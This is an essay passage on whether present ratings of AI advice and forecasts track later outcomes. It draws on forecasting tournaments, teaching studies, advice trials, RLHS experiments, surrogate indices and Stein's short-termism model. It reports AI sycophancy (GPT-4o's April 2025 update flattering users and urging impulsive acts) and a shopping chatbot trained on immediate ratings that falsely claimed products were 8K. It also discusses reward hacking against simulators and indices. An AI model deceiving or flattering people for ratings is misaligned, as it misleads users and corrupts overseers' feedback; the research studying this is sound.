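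The organizers later scored the first 38 questions to come due, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The institute studies forecasting methods and also runs tests of AI forecasters. Some of the largest errors concerned technology:

| Question | What happened | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
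|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes, in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability given to four AI results, including the Olympiad | All four occurred | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $7.50 per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.01 million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 |

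In every row, the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts. This made them less accurate about AI and more accurate about climate technology. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Both groups were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public, but the typical individual was no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of many forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, though it still didn't clearly beat the assumption that the trend would continue.

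Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of the various long-term risks. The most accurate participants were about as worried as the others, so giving their forecasts more weight would hardly have changed the group's answer. This doesn't prove that short-range skill is useless over longer periods, because nobody can yet check the forecasts about 2100.

The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war had the same problem. The specialists did better over the first 25 years, but their average probabilities for longer periods were almost the same as the non-specialists': 29 against 30 percent for the first 50 years, and 40 against 42 percent for the full century. In forecasts of the spread of nuclear weapons, by contrast, the group that did better at ten years also did better at 25. Early accuracy seems a better guide when the later question is about the same subject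 and has the same slow-acting causes.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median expert expected AI to beat superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. The institute said that year that its median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on AI benchmarks. By July, several AI systems had roughly matched the superforecasters.

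### Where AI forecasters stand

The benchmark in that survey is ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues created to compare AI forecasters on a standard set of questions. The questions come from data series, such as share prices, and from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and the superforecasters had 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. A system from Cassi AI ranked highest.

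Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs the other main comparison. Its professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025, as *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the site's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

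These results need some caution because the superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems answering newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although superforecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company compares the recent cup results to exhibition matches.

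AI systems may also be relying on human judgment. When GPT-4.5 could see a market's price, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. *The copier line* finds that 437 of 527 ForecastBench entries did significantly worse than the market prices they were shown. A system that relies on such prices would have less help with the sea wall, because there is unlikely to be a well-informed market price for it.

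All these tests cover short periods. The cup's questions had to resolve by September. ForecastBench publishes preliminary rankings about ten days after a system submits its forecasts and full rankings after 50 days. It also includes questions with longer horizons, but the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons, as Good Judgment points out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. The live comparisons began in 2024, so none could yet have scored an AI's five-year forecast.

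### What sixty days can show about 2080

A good record on short-range questions shows that a system can find relevant facts, use past frequencies and give sensible probabilities. The town needs all three skills, so it should reject a forecaster that fails on these questions. But a good record doesn't show that the system understands the slow changes that will matter most by 2080.

Suppose the forecaster underestimates sea-level rise by 2 millimetres a year. The error would be about a third of a millimetre after 60 days, too small to noticeably affect its score on any question, but about 11 centimetres by 2080, which could determine whether a storm overtops the wall. Another forecaster that had the correct rate but was slower to take account of news would score worse on most short-term questions and still give the better forecast for 2080.

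AI systems may still be able to forecast 2080. Some people showed real skill at forecasting 25 years ahead, and a system that reads more widely than any engineer may do better. Nobody knows how much room there is for improvement. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers whether the best people are already near the limit of what anyone could predict. If they are, AI forecasters would soon stop improving. That limit could be much further off for sea level than for the town's politics.

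The town also needs to know what would happen if it raised the wall and if it didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, but nobody has established how far this success extends to other kinds. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement.

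### When an inaccurate panel is still useful

Forecasts get worse as the horizon grows, but a present score can still be useful if it usually ranks better forecasts above worse ones. Suppose the true probability of overtopping is 0.2 and the engineers estimate 0.3. They would correctly score a forecast of 0.2 above one of 0.9, but wrongly score 0.35 above 0.2. With squared error, they rank two forecasts wrongly only if the forecasts' midpoint lies between the true probability and their own estimate. If they estimated 0.5 instead, they would also rank 0.7 above 0.2, but they would still rank 0.2 above 0.9.

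The 25-year results suggest when a panel is worth its cost. If the engineers know as much about their coast as the nuclear specialists knew about weapons programmes, their judgment should be a much better target than a base rate. If they know only as much as the border specialists did, scoring against a base rate would be nearly as good and much cheaper. Either way, the town should average many independent judgments, because averaging helped most at the longest horizon in the 25-year study, where much of the disagreement between forecasters seems to have been random error.

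Training an AI forecaster to match a panel does the most harm when the panel confidently dismisses something that then happens. Suppose developers in 2022 had scored AI forecasters against the superforecasters' 2.3 percent forecast for the Mathematical Olympiad. A system that predicted 50 percent would have received a penalty of about 0.23, and one that copied the panel would have received none. If the developers had scored the same two systems on the outcome, the penalties would have been 0.25 and about 0.95, respectively. Training on the panel's forecast would therefore have favoured the much less accurate system.

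The town could face this problem if its engineers thought a rapid collapse of polar ice was almost impossible. It could reduce the damage by asking about the collapse separately and giving less weight to agreement with the panel on that question. The engineers' judgment would still determine the score for gradual sea-level rise, which they have measured for years.

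## Whether advice judged good now turns out well

A forecaster states what will happen to the coast. The adviser's recommendation is good only if the town does better by following it than it would have otherwise, and nobody can observe that difference for a single town. If the town raises the wall and stays dry until 2080, it may still have wasted its money, because the old wall might have held. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a research proposal on a charitable funding website, distinguishes "state" forecasts of what the world will look like from "impact" forecasts of the difference an action makes.

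Researchers can measure a treatment's effect across many people by choosing at random who gets it. In the study that followed the proposal, Bernard and Schoenegger asked 511 people to predict the results of seven randomized trials that had measured effects for at least five years. Bernard reported on Manifund that experienced forecasters did better than academics and lay people. But neither the forecasters nor the academics consistently beat simple benchmarks, and extra details about a trial or its setting didn't noticeably improve predictions. So engineers who forecast the sea well may still be poor at judging how much a higher wall would achieve.

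Very few studies contain both a rating made at the time and a later outcome. One of the best concerns teaching.

### Teachers whom students rate highly

Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random within each core course, so strong students can't choose the best teachers. All the calculus professors used the same syllabus and exam. A single professor marked each exam question for every student, so a lenient marker could not favour their own class. Every student also had to take later courses that built on calculus. Carrell and West could therefore estimate how much each calculus professor had improved results in calculus and in those later courses.

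They ranked the professors on both measures and on students' ratings of how effectively each had helped them learn.

| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Student ratings and calculus results | 0.36 |
| Student ratings and results in later courses | −0.31 |
| Calculus results and results in later courses | −0.68 |

Students gave higher ratings to professors who improved their calculus results, and lower ratings to those who prepared them better for later courses. The professor who ranked last for students' results in later courses was sixth in the ratings and seventh for calculus results. Senior professors' students did worse on the calculus exam than junior professors' students, but better in later courses. Carrell and West could only guess that the less experienced professors kept closer to the exam, which all the professors had seen in advance.

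The effects were small. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised students' results, in calculus or in later courses, by about 5 percent of a standard deviation. The correlation of −0.68 between the two kinds of results is also uncertain, because the covariance used to calculate it was not statistically significant. The evidence on ratings is firmer. Carrell and West analysed six questions from the rating form, and higher ratings on each went with worse later results, at the 5 percent significance level for three questions and the 10 percent level for the other three.

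The town's engineers know much more about sea walls than new students know about engineering, so the engineers' marks should be a better guide. They could still make a similar mistake if the adviser's letter solved this year's problem neatly but made the next stage of the wall harder to build.

### What happened to people who took a chatbot's advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people, run for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests, and also received suggestions. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed personal matters said they had followed its advice, compared with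 59.5 percent of the control group. People followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

People who discussed a personal problem and got advice did not end up better off than the control group, who discussed hobbies. Immediately after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 points lower on a combined measure of well-being. At the follow-up the gap was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. Within the advice group, people who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but the same was true in the control group, where the suggestions were about hobbies. People who were ready to change something in their lives may have been more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

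The advice had looked acceptable when the chatbot gave it. The researchers trained an automatic grader on the judgments of clinicians, career coaches and family counsellors, and used it to block harmful messages. When they later reviewed the flagged messages, they judged only 0.09 percent of everything the chatbot had written to be potentially harmful. So advice can pass a safety check based on professional judgment and do no measurable good, although the check was only for harm and the researchers did not ask the professionals which advice was best. Straight after the conversation, participants rated the advice's safety, concreteness and value. These ratings did not predict whether they would follow the advice, but their stated intention to follow it did.

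The trial relied on people's own reports of what they had done, and three weeks is a short time to judge career advice. It also compared one chatbot conversation with another, so it can't show whether either was better than no conversation.

Revenue and profit are less subjective measures of how advice turns out. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, described a five-month experiment that gave a randomly chosen group of its 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to an assistant built on GPT-4. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 percent worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

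The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice. The difference seems to have come from which suggestions they acted on. The AI Institute at Harvard Business School asks whether someone who gets five ideas from an AI and picks the wrong one is better off than with no AI. An engineer who grades the adviser's letter can't answer that from the letter alone. If it contains four sound proposals and a cheap, weak one, the letter's value depends on which the council chooses.

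Ratings can also change as people get used to an adviser. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people discussed relationships with a language model every day for five days. Some of the models had information about the participant from a survey or earlier conversations. Changes in how competent, useful and close the model seemed depended more on repeated contact than on this information. If the engineers react the same way, they could give the adviser's tenth letter a different mark from an equally good first one. The trial measured attitudes and behaviour toward the AI, so it does not show whether the participants' relationships improved.

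### Advice that pleases

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Rating a response as soon as it is given can encourage this, as OpenAI saw when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

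The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's automatic tests looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI followed the positive ratings and later called this the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the software developer Willison, quotes an earlier company statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

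The testers' doubts were also a present judgment, so the timing of the judgments was not the whole problem. The testers were experienced model designers who spent time checking the model's behaviour, whereas a user who presses a thumb icon mostly records whether a reply was welcome. OpenAI did not report measurements of what happened to people who took the model's advice, so the episode is evidence that users' approval can conflict with expert judgment, but only indirect evidence about outcomes.

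Later research found the same tendency in other models. According to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in *Science* in March 2026 that chatbots tended to agree with people seeking personal advice, even those who described harmful or illegal behaviour. Akbulut and colleagues summarize the follow-up experiments as showing that sycophantic advice can make people less willing to act generously in a conflict, and that longer exposure can affect how satisfied they are with their social lives.

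People do reject some bad advice. Akbulut and colleagues also cite an experiment in which few participants adopted moral advice that came with a poor justification. In the UK trial, Luettgau and colleagues found no link between a model's overall sycophancy and whether people followed its advice. People did follow advice more often after flattering conversations, but the researchers had not planned to analyse kinds of sycophancy separately, and they did not vary the flattery at random.

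### Noise, bias and the best-rated letter

An engineer's mark may be wrong because of noise, which is error that varies by chance from one mark to the next. Averaging many independent marks removes most of the noise. A mark may also be wrong because of bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Averaging does not remove bias that the engineers share.

If the engineers give every letter two points too many, the best letter still comes first, so a bias that affects every letter equally does little harm. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found a pattern somewhat like this across 100 research projects. Forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments on average, yet their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. More confident forecasters were less accurate, so the town shouldn't give extra weight to its most confident engineer.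 Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, found that predictions by 640 professionals were both biased upward and too noisy to beat rules such as "behavioral interventions have no effect".

Bias does more damage when it favours some letters over others, and choosing the best-rated letter from a large batch increases the damage. Suppose the adviser drafts *n* letters and the town uses the one with the highest mark. Sound letters earn between 5 and 8 points. One letter in a hundred recommends a poor plan but earns 9, because it contains an argument that misleads every engineer. The town will use a misleading letter if the batch contains at least one, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

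| Letters drafted | Chance that the winning letter is misleading |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The town would get the same result from a panel of three engineers or three hundred, since the argument misleads all of them.

Noise also makes the best-marked letter look better than it is, but choosing that letter still helps. Suppose the letters' true values and the errors in one engineer's marks are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-marked of 100 letters will on average have a mark 3.5 points above the mean and a true value 1.8 points above it. If nine engineers mark independently and the town averages their marks, the best-marked letter's true value will on average be 2.4 points above the mean.

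More generally, let ρ be the correlation between marks and true values, and σ the standard deviation of the true values. If both are normally distributed, the winner's expected advantage over an average letter is

ρ × σ × *m*ₙ,

where *m*ₙ is the expected largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. When ρ is positive, a wider choice helps. When ρ is negative, a wider choice makes the result worse. If we treat Carrell and West's −0.31 as a correlation of this kind, a department that hired the best-rated of ten calculus professors would get someone about half a standard deviation below average at preparing students for later courses. With a hundred candidates, the shortfall would be about 0.8.

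Training has a similar effect to choosing the best letter, because it compares many answers and makes the better-rated ones more common. It can also change ρ. At first the adviser's letters may differ mainly in quality, so the marks are informative. Once training has removed the obviously poor letters, the remaining differences in marks may come mostly from how persuasive the letters are.

### Judging after a simulated result

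Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people prefer. People usually judge the answers right after reading them. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how this training affects a shopping chatbot. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and have three to choose from, but only the chatbot can see their features. The customer asks about them, decides whether to buy, and rates the service.

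The true benefit is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If the cheapest suitable television costs $800 and the customer pays $1,000 for another suitable one, the benefit is 0.8.

During training, a larger language model simulated the customer. As the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, its ratings rose while the true benefit to customers fell, eventually below zero. In one example, it claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

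To fix this, the researchers propose reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After the customer decides, a model simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out that the new television isn't 8K. The rater judges the conversation only after this simulation. The rater no longer has to predict how the purchase will turn out, so the chatbot gains much less by raising false hopes.

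Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after deciding, and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
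| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (buyers who returned the item) | 64% | 23% |

A developer could not have told from the first row which chatbot was better. For the chatbot trained on hindsight, higher immediate ratings went with greater true benefit. The researchers found no significant relationship for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, as we would expect if training on those ratings had made them stop indicating true benefit.

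The training also slightly affected performance on other tasks. On a standard test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings in the shop raised this to 0.700, and training on hindsight lowered it to 0.667.

This is unusually direct evidence that rating advice when it is given can reward bad advice, and that better-informed raters can correct this. But the participants weren't spending their own money, and the chatbots gave prepared answers. More importantly for the town, whether a television has 8K resolution is a simple fact, so the outcome is easy to simulate correctly.

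### Errors that hindsight removes and errors it may add

The town could train the adviser with simulated hindsight by simulating the coast after each letter, showing the engineers the result, and asking them for a mark. MONA argues against this, predicting that basing approval on results would bring back multi-step reward hacking, but it does not test simulated hindsight.

Liang and colleagues answer part of this objection. They keep the chatbot's words out of the simulator's input, so the chatbot can't use them to get a favourable result. They argue that the simulator's errors are then independent of what the chatbot says, so even an inaccurate simulator gives the chatbot no reason to distort anything.

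Simulated hindsight protects raters from the chatbot's false claims about a product. But the chatbot still influences what the customer buys, and the simulation starts from that purchase, so raters can be misled if the simulator misjudges it. If the simulator wrongly treated one brand's televisions as 8K, the chatbot would get higher ratings by steering customers to that brand. Likewise, if the coastal simulation relied on the flood gauge, the adviser could get higher ratings by persuading the town to move the gauge behind the warehouse.

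Whether it is safer to judge advice with a simulator or without one depends on how easily training finds each method's errors and how much harm they cause, not only on which errors are rarer before training. Suppose the simulator misjudges 2 percent of possible decisions, while engineers without it would approve 10 percent of bad letters. If training finds the simulator's 2 percent, the adviser may recommend little else. The same is true of the engineers' 10 percent.

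An experiment could settle this for a given type of task if it allowed both errors to occur. Researchers would need tasks whose true outcomes they could measure but keep out of training, and a simulator with a deliberate fault that made it overrate certain decisions. They would train some advisers on ratings made after a simulated result, and others on ratings by people who had the same time and help but could only predict the result. They would then compare the true outcomes of the two groups' advice, repeating the comparison with longer training and with faults that were harder to find.

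If the advisers trained on hindsight still did better after enough training to discover the fault, the objection would be much weaker. If they learned to steer people toward the overrated decisions, and the raters who only predicted did not reward that steering, the objection would be right for tasks of that kind. Existing experiments can't settle this. The shop experiment gave the chatbot ample opportunity to mislead customers but little to exploit in the simulator, and the MONA experiments did not measure how much real people gain from hindsight.

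The answer may also depend on the length of the simulation. Simulating fifty-four years of storms, repairs and council decisions leaves much more room for error than simulating the features of a television. Liang and colleagues say that complex processes with several stages will need more adaptive forms of hindsight.

### Estimating a late effect from early indicators

The town could also wait a few years and use real measurements instead of a simulation. The economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed a method for this, the surrogate index, which combines several early indicators into a prediction of a later outcome.

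Slides on the National Academies website describe a simple version. Researchers measure how a programme changes the early indicators, then use other data to estimate how each indicator affects the late outcome. They multiply the two figures for each indicator and add the results. To predict how an early childhood programme will affect adult poverty, for instance, they would multiply its effect on children's cognitive skills by the effect of those skills on later poverty, do the same for non-cognitive skills, and add the two results.

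Suppose the town injects a sealant into parts of its wall, chosen at random. After three winters, each treated section has 10 fewer cracks than the untreated sections and has sunk 2 centimetres less. Records from older walls suggest that each crack avoided prevents 0.01 floods over fifty years and each centimetre of sinking avoided prevents 0.1. The index predicts that the sealant will prevent

10 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.3 floods.

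The calculation assumes that the sealant affects flooding only through cracks and sinking. Suppose it also traps salt water around the steel inside the wall, and the corrosion causes 0.5 extra floods. The sealant then causes 0.2 more floods overall, although both indicators improved and the town measured them correctly.

Calculus exams may be a real example of this failure. If students who do well in calculus usually do well in engineering, an index based on exam results would predict that professors who raise those results also raise later results. Carrell and West found no such benefit. A professor can raise exam marks in ways that don't carry over to later work, and can also improve later work in ways the exam doesn't measure.

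The figures from older walls must also reflect causes, not just associations. Towns that repair cracks promptly may also keep their drains clear. If clear drains prevented the floods, sealing cracks alone would achieve less than the index predicts.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested the method on 200 Netflix experiments that compared 1,098 variants of the company's recommendation systems with existing versions. They asked whether 14 days of data would have led to the same conclusions as 63 days. Their indicators were early values of the same outcome they wanted to predict.

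The index and the 63-day measure agreed about 95 percent of the time, but most variants had no significant effect on either, so agreement was fairly easy. Of the variants that would have launched based on the index, 79 percent also had a significant benefit after 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. Those launches would have included 65 percent of all the variants with a significant benefit after 63 days.

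Netflix can tolerate missing a third of its good ideas because shorter experiments leave time to run more experiments. The researchers estimate that about 53 percent more would make up the loss. With only one wall, the town can't compensate this way. The test was also easier than predicting a distant outcome, because the 63-day average included the first 14 days, so 22 percent of the period being predicted had already been observed. For a wall that has to last 54 years, the same share would be twelve years.

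Predictions from early indicators can be too high or too low. Across nine long-running trials in development economics, surrogate estimates were on average lower than the effects researchers eventually measured. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, lists cases in which early values of an outcome predict later ones poorly, including outcomes that consist of rare events, such as travel bookings, and radical changes to a product. Both apply to the town, since overtopping is rare and a new type of wall would have no close precedent. The town would learn more from cracks and sinking than from three winters without a flood.

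Even a good index could fail if the town used it to train the adviser. The link between cracks and floods was found in walls whose owners had no reason to care about the crack count itself. An adviser rewarded for the index would look for the easiest way to lower that count, and a thin layer of cement over the cracks would lower it as much as a repair. The town would do better to keep the index out of the adviser's score and show it to the engineers, who could ask why the cracks had disappeared.

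## Share prices and managers' neglect of the long term

The surrogate index turns early measurements into a present estimate of a long-term result. Stock markets produce a similar estimate every trading day, because a share's price depends on what investors expect the company to earn over its lifetime. Many companies tie their managers' pay to that price. This gives those managers a present-tense objective about distant profits, and economists have long disagreed about whether it leads them to neglect those profits.

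### How much of a price rests on the distant future

Investors value a future payout at less than the same payout today. If they require a yearly return of *r*, and a share will pay *D*ₜ in *t* years' time, the share is worth

*P* = *D*₁/(1 + *r*) + *D*₂/(1 + *r*)² + *D*₃/(1 + *r*)³ + …

If payouts grow at a steady rate *g*, the sum simplifies to *D*₁/(*r* − *g*), and the fraction of the price that comes from payouts after year *T* is ((1 + *g*)/(1 + *r*))ᵀ.

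Suppose a company runs the harbour behind the town's sea wall. It will pay a dividend of $4 a share next year, and investors require an annual return of 8 percent. The share price depends heavily on how fast they expect the dividend to grow.

| Yearly growth in payouts | Share price | Part of the price from payouts after year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 | 46% |
| 2% | $67 | 56% |
| 4% | $100 | 69% |
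| 6% | $200 | 83% |

On ordinary assumptions, at least half of a share's price comes from profits more than ten years away. At 4 percent growth, about $13 of the $100 comes from payouts after 2080.

An investor doesn't have to wait for those payouts. If the harbour company strengthens its quay and buyers understand the benefit, the share price rises now, and a shareholder who sells next week shares in the gain. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* makes this point about a company that modernizes, and concludes that impatient shareholders alone don't explain why companies are short-sighted. Investors must also be setting the price wrongly or lack the information to set it correctly.

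### Whether prices follow later payouts

In 1981, the economist Robert Shiller tested whether share prices behave like good forecasts. For each past year, he worked out what an investor with perfect foresight would have paid, by discounting the dividends that companies went on to pay. Call this figure *P*\*. If the actual price *P* was the best forecast of *P*\*, the forecast error should have been unrelated to *P*, and therefore

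Var(*P*\*) = Var(*P*) + Var(error).

Share prices should vary less than the values they predict. Weather forecasts likewise vary less than the weather, since a good forecaster's probabilities of rain stay between 0 and 1 while each outcome is either 0 or 1. But Shiller found that American share prices had moved much more than later dividends could justify.

One reply is that Shiller's main test held the required return constant. If investors in the harbour company come to require 7 percent instead of 8, the $100 share rises to $133 with no change in its payouts. Prices could therefore swing widely even if investors forecast dividends well. But this reply doesn't explain why required returns change so much, and the reason might be that investors' moods change.

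Other critics objected to the statistics. Managers keep dividends smooth, and dividends may have no fixed trend to which they return, so a single century of data can make future dividends look more predictable than they were to investors at the time. Those investors may have had good reason to fear a collapse that never happened.

If prices do contain a lot of noise, it may hurt managers. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* names excess volatility as one of two likely ways that short-term trading harms investment, because it could make capital more expensive. A manager who must sell his shares soon also faces the risk that the price will be wrong on the day he sells. But Stein (1989) showed in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* that managers can be short-sighted even when prices are right.

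### Waste without deception

Stein was answering Michael Jensen, an economist who thought managers would neglect the long term only if they cared too little about the share price or misunderstood it. Jensen argued that inflated earnings can't systematically fool investors, so a manager who damages his company's future only lowers its share price. Stein agreed that investors are not fooled but denied that this protects the company.

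In a simplified version of his argument, the share price rises by $3 for every $1 of unexpected earnings, because investors take high earnings as a sign of more to come. The manager puts a weight of 0.4 on today's share price and 0.6 on the company's true value. He can raise the company's earnings this year by *b* dollars a share, for instance by skipping inspections of the quay, but this lowers its true value by *b*²/2 dollars a share.

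An extra dollar of earnings raises the manager's payoff by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 through the share price, whatever investors expect, and lowers it by 0.6 × *b* through the true value. He stops when the two effects are equal, at *b* = 2, by which point he has destroyed 2²/2 = $2 of value.

Investors can do this calculation too. They expect $2 of inflation, subtract it from the earnings they see, and lower the price by the $2 of damage. If the company would be worth $100 under an honest manager, the possibilities are:

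| Inflation investors expect | Actual inflation | Share price | True value | Manager's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 2 | 106 | 98 | 101.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 2 | 0 | 92 | 100 | 96.8 |

The third row shows the equilibrium. The price is exactly right, and the manager has gained nothing by inflating earnings. But if he alone stops, investors see earnings $2 below what they expected, conclude that the business is weaker than they thought, and take $6 off the price, which leaves him 1.2 worse off.

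Everyone would prefer the first row, but it isn't stable, because a manager whom investors trusted completely could gain 1.2 by inflating. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Jensen's argument fails because the manager can't choose what investors expect.

The more the manager cares about the price, the more he wastes. If he puts a weight *w* on the price, he chooses *b* = 3*w*/(1 − *w*). He destroys about $0.28 a share at a weight of 0.2 and about $10 a share at a weight of 0.6.

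### Where the three dollars come from

In Stein's full model, a company's earnings have a lasting part that drifts over time and a passing part that averages out to zero. Nobody can observe the two separately, including the manager. Investors estimate the lasting part from all past earnings and give the latest figure a weight of

α₀ = √(*k*²/4 + *k*) − *k*/2,

where *k* is the variance of the lasting changes divided by the variance of the passing part. If *k* is one-eighth, α₀ is about 0.3. Investors then treat 30 cents of each surprising dollar as permanent. At a required return of 10 percent, 30 cents a year forever is worth $3.

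The manager can borrow from next year's earnings by rejecting or abandoning good investments. The first investments he gives up return barely more than *r*, but each further dollar requires him to give up better ones. If he will sell a fraction π of his shares at today's price, he keeps borrowing until the next dollar costs

(1 + *r*)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα₀/*r*)

of next year's earnings. With π = 0, this is 1 + *r*, and he rejects only investments that return less than investors require. With π = 0.05 and the figures above, it is about 1.33. The manager then turns down investments that would return as much as 33 percent, though shareholders would be content with 10.

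The argument covers only investments that outsiders can't distinguish from ordinary costs, so it excludes easily seen ones such as a new factory. Stein's examples of hidden investment include assigning more staff to look after clients, which earns loyalty later but looks like a rise in expenses now. A company may also keep its prices low to win customers who will stay for years, in which case managers who neglected the future would charge too much.

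π does not have to represent a manager's plan to sell his shares. It can stand for the chance of a takeover, in which he would have to give them up at the market price, or for the company's need to raise money by issuing new ones. Stein therefore sees a benefit in cash reserves and in defences against takeovers, because they make today's price matter less. Jensen thought that such protection lets managers waste money on projects they like. Both effects can be real, and the model doesn't say which is larger.

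### What investors can see

Lucian Bebchuk and Lars Stole showed in 1993 that short-term objectives can also cause managers to invest too much. When investors can't see how much a company invests, its manager cuts investment to improve the company's current earnings, much as in Stein's model. When investors can see the amount but not how good the projects are, they take heavy investment as a sign of good projects, so managers invest too much to give that impression.

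Suppose investing *x* in a project of quality *q* adds *qx* − *x*²/2 to a company's value. The best amount to invest is *x* = *q*, which adds 8 for a good project with *q* = 4 and 2 for a poor one with *q* = 2. The managers again give the share price a weight of 0.4 and true value a weight of 0.6.

If investors assumed that anyone who invested 4 had a good project, a manager with a poor one would also invest 4. His project would add nothing at that scale, but he would get 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 from the price, compared with 2 for investing the right amount. Investors would learn to distrust an investment of 4. The manager of the good project can still convince them by investing 4.8, because the other manager would get only 1.92 by matching him. The good project then adds 7.68 instead of 8, so proving that it is good wastes 0.32.

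Better disclosure can therefore lead managers to spend too much on research instead of too little, if shareholders learn the size of the budget but nothing about the research itself. Investors learn something from this overspending, whereas they learn nothing from the waste in Stein's model.

### Evidence that managers sacrifice value

John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal asked financial executives what they would do if they were about to miss an earnings target. Many said they would cut spending on research, advertising and maintenance, or delay a worthwhile project. This is unflattering to admit, which makes it more believable. But managers also benefit from blaming the stock market for their decisions, and their answers don't show how much value companies lose.

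Stein cites an older survey, taken from James Abegglen and George Stalk, of about 500 large American and Japanese companies. American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives, and Japanese executives ranked it last. The difference fits Stein's account, because Japanese managers had less to fear from hostile takeovers, but the two countries also differed in many other ways.

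John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed American companies with similar private ones, which have no daily share price. The listed companies invested less and responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news. The difference between industries is the most useful finding for Stein's theory, because a strong reaction corresponds to a high α₀. A difference between listed and private companies alone could have other causes. Companies choose whether to list, and private owners may invest too much because nobody disciplines them.

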